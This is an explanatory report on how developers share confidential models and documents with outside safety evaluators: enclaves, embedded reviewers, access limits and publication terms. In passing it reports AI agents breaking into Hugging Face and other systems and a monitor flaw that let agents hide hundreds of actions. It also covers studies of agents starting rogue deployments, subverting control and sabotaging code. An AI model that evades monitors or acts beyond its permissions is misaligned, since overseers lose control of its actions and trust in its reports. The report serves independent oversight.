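A trial that Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 involved real secrets. It ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google had released the year before, on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. The questions, which no model had processed before, covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test of harmful content relevant to Singapore.

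Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so AVERI then had to protect any hazardous ones. Trask and colleagues don't report the number of questions or the model's scores. The trial is evidence that the procedure can work, but not evidence of whether the model was safe.

The paper reports several weaknesses. Normally, each party may hide parts of its code as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering work to rewrite, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect and that the list did not cover. According to the paper, unknown code could copy a party's data out of the enclave.

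Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation reports. The evaluators therefore had to rely on Google for part of the protection they wanted from it. A later trial could reduce this problem by using another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

Large models also need many GPUs. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 of them just to hold the weights. Trask and colleagues leave large clusters to future work. The 2024 report warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal proprietary information about the model. Both reports cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the slowdown from using an enclave, but neither trial measured it.

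The evaluators in the 2026 trial benefited from keeping their questions private, but they had only black-box access, as they would through an ordinary API. Nobody has yet shown that an enclave can give an outside evaluator white-box access to a large, confidential model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes a gap between the auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

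Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain models, because if a model altered its test environment, the environment would no longer match the attestation and the system would halt. However, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes attestation as a measurement of the software loaded at launch, so detecting a later change would require further checks. Even with those checks, enclaves wouldn't have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests, where the internet connection was already open.

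### Documents and the people who read them

Encryption can protect a report until somebody reads it. After that, the developer depends on the reader and on controls over what the reader can take away.

One such control is a reading room, where the evaluator reads the developer's documents in an office or on a remote computer that blocks copying, printing and downloading. Hurel and colleagues' table of controls lists measures that serve the same purpose under other names, "secure handling environments" and "no-export environments". No copy remains on the evaluator's laptop for a thief to find or a departing employee to keep. A reader can still remember a short description of a safeguard weakness or photograph the screen.

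A developer can also reduce the number of people who read its confidential results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) refers to "clean teams", which companies use before a merger. A few people see both companies' confidential records and pass on only the conclusions that others need. An evaluator could use a clean team to read a developer's internal results, but the team's colleagues would then have to trust conclusions they couldn't check.

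A forum post, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, suggests replacing a human intermediary with a trusted AI model inside a secure box. For example, the model might read all of OpenAI's internal test reports and tell METR whether any of them contradicted its findings. METR wouldn't have to rely only on OpenAI's word, but it would have to trust the model's reading, and a misleading sentence in one of the reports might fool the model as easily as it would fool a person.

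The remaining controls are ordinary ones from computer security and contract law. Hurel and colleagues assign responsibility for every control in their table either to the developer or to both parties jointly. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, and both parties share responsibility for all the contractual ones. The party responsible for a control may not bear most of its cost, so the last column below gives a separate judgement of who would.

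| Control | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Responsible | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that expire automatically | Use of a forgotten login after the test | Misuse during the test; files already downloaded | Developer | Developer, with delays for the evaluator if the test overruns |
| Least privilege: each account opens only what its task requires | Moving from one model or folder to another | Misuse of what the task does require | Developer | Developer, and the evaluator when it needs more |
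| Reading room | Copied files and lost laptops | Memory, notes and photographs | Developer | Developer for the room; evaluator for travel and the loss of its own tools |
| Vetting of staff | Some dishonest or compromised employees | Honest mistakes; people who change later | Joint | Mostly the evaluator and its staff |
| Confidentiality contract | Disclosure by people who fear a penalty | Accidents and theft | Joint | Both for lawyers; mostly the evaluator for the legal risk |
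| Data destruction | Theft of old copies | What people remember; copies nobody listed | Joint | Evaluator, and anyone who later wants to recheck the result |
| Breach notice | A slow response to a leak | The leak itself | Joint | Mostly the evaluator, which has to report its own failure |

Least privilege is one of the easiest of these controls to apply, since it mostly requires setting up accounts carefully. It might have stopped the group that used Claude Mythos Preview, if the anonymous source was right about how the group got in.

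A less obvious drawback of destroying data is that it can erase evidence of incidents nobody has noticed yet. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August. If everyone holding the transcripts from that test had deleted them after six months, the break-in would probably have remained unknown. A developer could instead require the evaluator to move old transcripts to encrypted offline storage. That would preserve the evidence but leave some risk that a determined thief could reach it.

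A breach notice helps most when the developer can still cancel a key or fix a weakness. Hurel and colleagues also propose assessing an evaluator's security before giving it access, which is more useful for findings that can't be made secret again after a leak.

Vetting can conflict with the short time evaluators get. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra, and a background check that began on the first day might not have finished by the last. An evaluator could have its staff vetted in advance, but it would have to pay to vet people who might never work on a sensitive model. If every developer insisted on its own check, the evaluator would pay to have the same people vetted several times. A shared security standard, which Hurel and colleagues also recommend, could reduce that duplication.

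Philanthropy has funded much of the development of enclaves. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a grant to OpenMined of $10,943,400 over two years from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In each evaluation, the developer and the evaluator decide which of them will launch and pay for the enclave. A large developer can afford this more easily than a small nonprofit, but the party that launches the enclave can also turn it off. An evaluator that lets the developer do this would be wise to get a written promise that the developer won't stop the test if the results look bad.

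## How much can evaluators working inside a company be shown?

An API or an enclave can limit what an evaluator receives because everything passes through software, which can block a file or revoke an access key. Embedded evaluators also learn from meetings, internal documents and conversations with staff, and software can't redact what people say in person.

Much of the value of embedding comes from this unfiltered material. An engineer might mention over lunch that a monitor was off for part of a training run, which an evaluator working through an API would have had no reason to ask about. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. But the same engineer might also explain why the training run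 worked so well, which would be valuable information for a rival.

Embedding evaluators also makes some leaks less likely because, as with a reading room, they don't need to keep copies on their own computers. Theft from evaluators is a concern. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for publicly available models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

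The risk is therefore that evaluators will remember confidential information rather than copy files. AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. So far, companies have responded mostly with rules about who may come in, whom evaluators may talk to and what they may publish afterwards.

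### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, took part in two exercises at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In one, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first allowed the researchers two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

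OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much visiting evaluators should see. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, the researcher who was METR's main technical contact, worried that METR would get too little access.

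The three researchers had more access than they could use in six days. They acknowledged handing much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Wider access would not have solved this problem without more time or people.

The other exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August and tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities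 that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on this second exercise. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. So readers know that OpenAI removed some findings, but not which ones or whether those findings would change their view of the system. OpenAI had a good reason to keep any unfixed flaws private, but that doesn't explain why the evaluators couldn't describe in general terms what was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

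METR had done similar work for a similar length of time at Anthropic earlier in the year, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring system.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had suspected them of leaking information about its models' architectures to an outside safety researcher.

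Architectures matter for safety because some designs might let a model reason at length without writing its reasoning down. Evaluators and the developer's own monitors would then lose the chain of thought, one of their best sources of evidence. Over the summer, Greenblatt drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI and says he shared it with Greenblatt only after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him.

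On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers about a week later.

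In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full, OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company adds that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they had described in public, and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company.

Korbak and Balesni describe different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without saying which messages it meant. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

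According to Financial Express, Wang says OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did that OpenAI objected to.

Associated Press (2026) notes that OpenAI's statement was no more specific about the reasons. Nobody has publicly established what information the company believes the researchers mishandled, whether any of it reached Greenblatt, or who spoke to *The Information*. Greenblatt denies being the source. He has since joined METR. Both METR and Redwood say they take confidentiality seriously.

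Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a rule about approved channels without revealing any secrets. OpenAI says that Signal was not approved, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Disappearing messages to an outsider are a problem for a security team even if they are innocent, because nobody can check them later. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They limit what a thief could read on a stolen phone, but they leave an honest employee with no record of what was sent.

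The rules may have been unclear too. In their open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers said the company was writing its policies as the Hugging Face investigation went along, and that their former colleagues no longer knew what they were allowed to do with outside experts. Korbak told the *Journal* that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. These reports of fear come from people with a grievance against the company, and OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. But if employees think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably talk less, and evaluators would learn little more by working inside the company.

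Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. A written list of forbidden subjects would help employees more than a general instruction to be careful, because it would also show them what they could safely discuss.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic adopted such a list in its agreement with METR, announced on 15 October. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

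On other subjects, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. (Alignment is the extent to which a model pursues the goals its developer intended.) Usually, by contrast, an employee needs permission to tell an outsider anything.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in a few defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted text. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. By contrast, METR had needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

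The exclusion of architectures is the hardest part of the agreement to assess. Anthropic justifies it by saying that architectures have a high risk of leaking, and a design is easier to remember and more useful to a rival than most test results. But the dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about architectures, and someone familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

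METR can partly avoid this problem by testing the finished model. To check whether a new design has made the chain of thought less informative, METR could give the model tasks that require several steps of reasoning and see whether the steps appear in the text, without needing to know how the design works. But it couldn't run this test before the model is built, when a warning would be easiest to act on. Anthropic could tell METR whether a planned model would write down less of its reasoning without revealing the design, but METR would then be relying on another assurance from the developer.

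The scope of the exclusion is also uncertain. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a shorter Reuters report, says that Anthropic can redact "certain model architecture details", which is narrower than all architecture details. The difference matters because METR's staff will read internal documents that probably discuss architecture, training and risk together.

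Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell, of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs, replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that bank examiners work in whole teams and have decades of established procedure to draw on. He expects six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his point, though METR's staff at Anthropic should have much longer than six days.

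METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, which is in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier would receive more information and could publish without approval, though with redactions, which they could dispute.

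### OpenAI's programme with four organisations

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four research labs, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gave each lab a narrow task and the material for it, whereas Anthropic gave one evaluator broad access.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six to work within OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. It will check whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research can use the last question to examine one effect of a model's architecture without necessarily seeing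 the design.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. It will be able to sample saved versions of the model from that run and read records of the model's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is less than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two organisations have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

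Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. OpenAI says this work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the most detailed public terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. They can ask for more during the review. OpenAI will decide whether to grant each request, and Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

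At least one of the models is for internal use only. Transluce can't publish any results about it, so the public will see only the results for released models. An internal model may be more capable than anything the public can use, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models running inside companies. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read them.

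OpenAI and the evaluators also had to decide how to treat information from conversations. Apollo Research can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo Research could check the monitoring records and report any gap it found. If the records were missing, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could say so publicly and explain how this limited its conclusions.

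This rule protects against errors as well as leaks, since the engineer might have misremembered which weekend it was. But it gives OpenAI the most control over claims with no written record, which are also the ones evaluators most need to talk to people about, though each refusal would somewhat damage OpenAI's reputation.

### The arrangements compared

The table sets out the known terms of each arrangement. "Not reported" means that public accounts leave the point open.

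| Developer and evaluator | Systems visible | Staff reachable | Excluded material | Funding | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: METR and Greenblatt, Hugging Face investigation | Records of the agents' activity | Korbak as main technical contact | Intellectual property | METR takes no payment | Public report in August |
| OpenAI: METR and Redwood, test of monitoring | Internal code and documents | Some technical staff | Not reported | METR takes no payment | Broad summary, with redactions the evaluators could not disclose |
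| Anthropic: METR | Roughly what its risk assessment teams see | Employees generally | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | METR takes no payment | No approval needed; METR may dispute redactions |
| Anthropic: Accenture | Less than METR | Not reported | Not reported | Anthropic pays | Narrower rights than METR |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; others once OpenAI knows | Material withheld for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Not reported | Two reports; no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
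| OpenAI: METR, November programme | Saved models and records from one training run | Not reported | Other training runs, in this phase | METR takes no payment | Findings after OpenAI's redactions |
| OpenAI: Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Pre-approved researchers | Whatever OpenAI declines to add | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Editorial control, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
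| OpenAI: Goodfire | Model internals during training | OpenAI researchers | Not reported | Not reported | Some findings |

Anthropic's agreement with METR has the broadest stated terms of these, but they are known mainly from Anthropic's own announcement, and METR had not responded to Reuters when the news was first reported. Transluce and Apollo Research have published their own accounts of their restrictions.

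OpenAI's terms improved between the summer and November. METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions to their summary, but Apollo Research and Transluce are allowed to explain how redactions affect their conclusions. When an evaluator can say what it could not check, readers can use that to judge the rest of its report.

### Is this "employee-like access"?

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

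Critics object most to the limits on conversation. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks only two of the four evaluators can really talk to employees, and she points out that none can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

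A short list of contacts could easily miss the people who know about a problem. Suppose 400 employees work on training and safety, eight of them know that a particular test was flawed, and an evaluator may talk to 20. If OpenAI drew the 20 names at random, the chance of including at least one of the eight would be about 34%. With 60 names it would be about 73%. But OpenAI won't choose at random. It might pick the best-informed people, which would improve the odds, or leave out the people most critical of the company.

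The rule about unlisted employees matters more than the length of the list. An employee who thinks a manager has hidden a bad result probably will mind if OpenAI knows about the conversation, especially after the October dismissals, while one with a minor technical correction won't. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. That would solve this problem, but the developer couldn't check what its employees had disclosed.

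Access to Slack would be harder to grant safely. Years of messages would contain architectures, business plans and personal matters, and an evaluator could search them all in an afternoon. But a developer could limit access to selected channels. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt partly through OpenAI's internal Slack during the Hugging Face investigation, so OpenAI has apparently given an outsider some form of access before.

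OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the evaluators are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims.

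The reply is partly fair. An evaluator with a defined question doesn't need to see everything, and in Apollo Research's case the material on offer seems well matched to the questions. OpenAI is offering far more than any evaluator could get through an API. Its post, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists source code, training data and discussions with engineers among the resources it will share where an evaluation needs them.

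But being limited to a defined question is also the main difference between an evaluator and an employee, who can notice something odd in an unrelated project and ask about it. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator might come across evidence of a broken commitment by accident, but would have to ask OpenAI for access to pursue it.

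There is also a dispute over which promise OpenAI should be held to. The company says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September and that calls for independent assessment of their safety controls. The programme could well satisfy that agreement but fall short of what Altman offered. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he heard outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked his colleagues why these talks were necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak now calls the promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI could still prove him wrong, since it intends to give Transluce broader access in a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

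### Commercial ties

Evaluators need more than access to be independent. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, appears to fail that test. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two announced a partnership in December 2025, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation, which Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead.

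The payment is a separate issue from the joint business. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and an auditor with many clients can afford to lose one. According to Tom's Guide, the letter objects to the joint business, which may be worth much more to Accenture than the evaluation and could suffer if the relationship worsened.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's evaluators must be independent, for example by not holding shares in the company or receiving funding from it. Accenture could hardly meet that condition if Anthropic covers its fees. Anthropic may apply the condition only to evaluators with METR's level of access, or may not count payment for the work as funding. It has acknowledged that there are no settled standards yet for funding evaluators.

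Goodfire's independence is less clear. thezvi relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence. But Goodfire will use its own platform to help OpenAI debug its training runs, which thezvi says looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire would also be poorly placed to judge the safety of a run it had helped fix.

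Evaluators that take no fee can avoid much of this if they can find money elsewhere. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, which makes it easier to pay for six people to work inside Anthropic. A small nonprofit might have to choose between taking the developer's money and not working inside the company. Even METR depends on developers for access to their models and systems, and a developer that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back.

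## Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

An evaluator can know more than it is free to publish, as METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. The contract usually determines who makes the final decision. It may let the developer approve the whole text or remove only certain kinds of information, or it may let the evaluator decide after consulting the developer. An evaluator can also publish its verdict and keep the evidence private.

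### The developer approves the text

Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, an evaluator may use its results for non-commercial research if it reveals nothing confidential and gets OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

Requiring approval lets a developer catch secrets that the evaluator didn't recognise. For example, an evaluator might publish a table of response times without realising that a rival could use them to estimate the model's size. But the developer can also delay or withhold an embarrassing report, or dispute its accuracy until the wording becomes vague. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and don't limit the grounds on which it may refuse.

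Some results stay confidential even after the model is released, because the confidentiality rule for unreleased models also covers any version or snapshot that the public can't use on the planned publication date. Suppose an evaluator finds that a July snapshot sabotages code, and OpenAI releases a later version in September. The July outputs stay confidential, though they may be the best evidence that something went wrong in training. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people may still be using the model.

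The terms of the contract are confidential too. An evaluator that signed this version would need permission to tell readers that OpenAI could veto its report. The excerpts OpenAI published show its general position, but readers still can't see how a particular contract differs from them.

The Future of Life Institute collected publication terms for models released in 2025, partly from the companies' own survey answers.

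| Developer | When an evaluator may publish | The developer's own account of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After company review, with possible redactions | Anthropic wrote its own summary of the key findings |
| OpenAI | Tests of the released model: no approval needed. Tests before release: after review and approval | Evaluators check the facts; OpenAI has the final say over the system card |
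| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Google staff wrote the reports internally and did not name the evaluators |
| xAI | After company review, with possible redactions | Not stated |
| Z.ai | After release, without approval | Not stated |

Z.ai's written terms restrict publication the least, but the only evaluator the institute names for Z.ai is an academy subordinate to China's industry ministry, which may have its own reasons not to publish. OpenAI's less restrictive rule covers independent tests of a released model, which outsiders can often run without OpenAI's help. Tests that could affect a release decision happen before release, and reports on them need OpenAI's approval.

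OpenAI's control over the system card matters because far more people will probably read the card than the evaluator's own report. OpenAI asks evaluators to confirm that its summary is factually correct. An evaluator could honestly confirm every sentence even if OpenAI had left out the evaluator's main concern.

### The developer may remove only listed kinds of information

Anthropic's October agreement with METR lists the categories of information that can be removed. These cover the secrets both sides had in mind when they signed, and a result can't be removed just because it is bad.

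A broad category of removable information can still include an entire finding. If METR discovered that a new design let a model plan without writing its plans down, most sentences explaining the danger would also describe the model's architecture, so Anthropic could remove them all without breaking the agreement. METR could reduce the loss by putting the finding and the secret in different sentences. Readers would then still learn that monitors that read the model's reasoning now miss more, even if Anthropic removed the sentence explaining why.

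California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part. The law lists the grounds for redacting these documents: a redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Developers must describe each redaction's character and justification as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

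New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, also allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees and customers. It required developers to keep the unredacted safety protocol while the model was in use and for five years afterward. The state later agreed to amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

SB 53's requirement to keep the unredacted original may deter improper redactions more than its requirement to explain them. A developer could describe a redaction in a few bland words and claim that saying more would reveal the secret. But if it redacted a failed test as a trade secret, it would have to keep evidence of having done so for years. The law covers only the developer's own documents, though, and gives an outside evaluator no right to publish a separate report.

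A government evaluator can use a shorter list of reasons for withholding information because it has no product to protect. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends withholding sensitive details where sharing them could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the validity of a test. It doesn't include commercial interest as a reason. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the piece gives examples of sensitive details, such as datasets on chemical, biological or cyber threats and insights into jailbreaks.

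These grounds still allow an evaluator to publish much about a dangerous result. If a model attacked a simulated computer outside its task during a test, the evaluator could publish how often this happened, in how many runs, with which safeguards on, and how an earlier model behaved under the same conditions. None of that would help someone repeat the attack. The evaluator could withhold the commands, the prompts and the flaw the model exploited, as SecureBio did when it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol knew a way past DNA screening.

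The rate would be hard to interpret without the test conditions. Readers would need the number of runs to judge how precise the rate was. If the evaluator had switched the filters off, the rate could be quite different from what an ordinary customer would encounter. The Canadian Institute wants evaluators to report the configuration they tested, along with uncertainty and possible sources of error, none of which would help an attacker much.

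### The evaluator decides after consultation

METR had final say over the text of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but not over every fact in it. METR investigated whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI.

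METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR used the cleared material in a public report that did not need any company's approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust. A company with a veto might well have tried to soften that conclusion. The arrangement kept the companies from changing it but let them keep control over their own secrets.

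METR's own caution could still affect its conclusion. METR says it needs strong working relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It had a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The companies removed some interesting supporting details, and METR didn't mark those gaps because it judged that the missing details had little bearing on its conclusions.

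The companies could also leave the project without any public announcement at any point before they approved the release of their information. There is no public sign that any did, but if silent exits became normal, they could distort the public record. If evaluators completed 20 assessments, 16 of them favourable, and three of the four criticised companies withdrew, the public would see 17 reports, 94% of them favourable instead of 80%. Publishing the list of participants at the start would expose withdrawals, but might also deter some companies from joining.

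A right to publish is worth less to an evaluator that fears losing access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) counts unrestricted publication as one part of independence, along with being able to choose what to test, keep testing from one model to the next, and try to break a system without risking access to it. In the 12 projects it studied, all concerned with African languages, users or institutions, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the funding, computing or model access had at most partial independence. METR probably has much more money than most of these groups had, so the parallel is loose, but it also depends on developers for access.

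### The evaluator publishes a verdict on private evidence

A financial auditor publishes an opinion on a company's accounts, while most of the records behind it stay private. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage of AVERI and many co-authors, proposes something similar for AI. The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair.

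Because the summary must be fair as well as factually correct, an auditor could refuse to sign one that omitted its main worry, even if every remaining sentence were true. The company could correct factual errors in the draft and respond to its conclusions, and the auditor would keep a record of those responses. Disagreements about redactions would go to arbitration or, once one exists, to a body that sets standards for the field.

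This protects almost all of a developer's secrets, but readers must trust the verdict. A developer could look for a lenient auditor, and outsiders could not tell a careless favourable verdict from a careful one. The paper recommends an oversight body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Such a body could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access and compare the results. Until it exists, readers can judge a verdict by little except the auditor's reputation.

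Auditors should also disclose in their verdict how much they relied on information from the company. The paper defines four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on that information at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception only at the highest. Brundage and his co-authors think the top two levels are not yet feasible, so even the most careful attestation available today could not rule it out. They also want a verdict to expire when its assumptions no longer hold, since a company may change its model or safeguards within weeks of the audit.

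### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

In 2025 METR tested a compromise in which Anthropic published most of a report and METR checked the rest. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of autonomous actions that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions.

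METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four criteria for judging the redactions:

1. Scope: what kinds of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Justification: does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly?
3. Balance: do the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency?
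4. Materiality: does any removed passage bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that these reasons applied to the removed text. METR also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction where it occurred.

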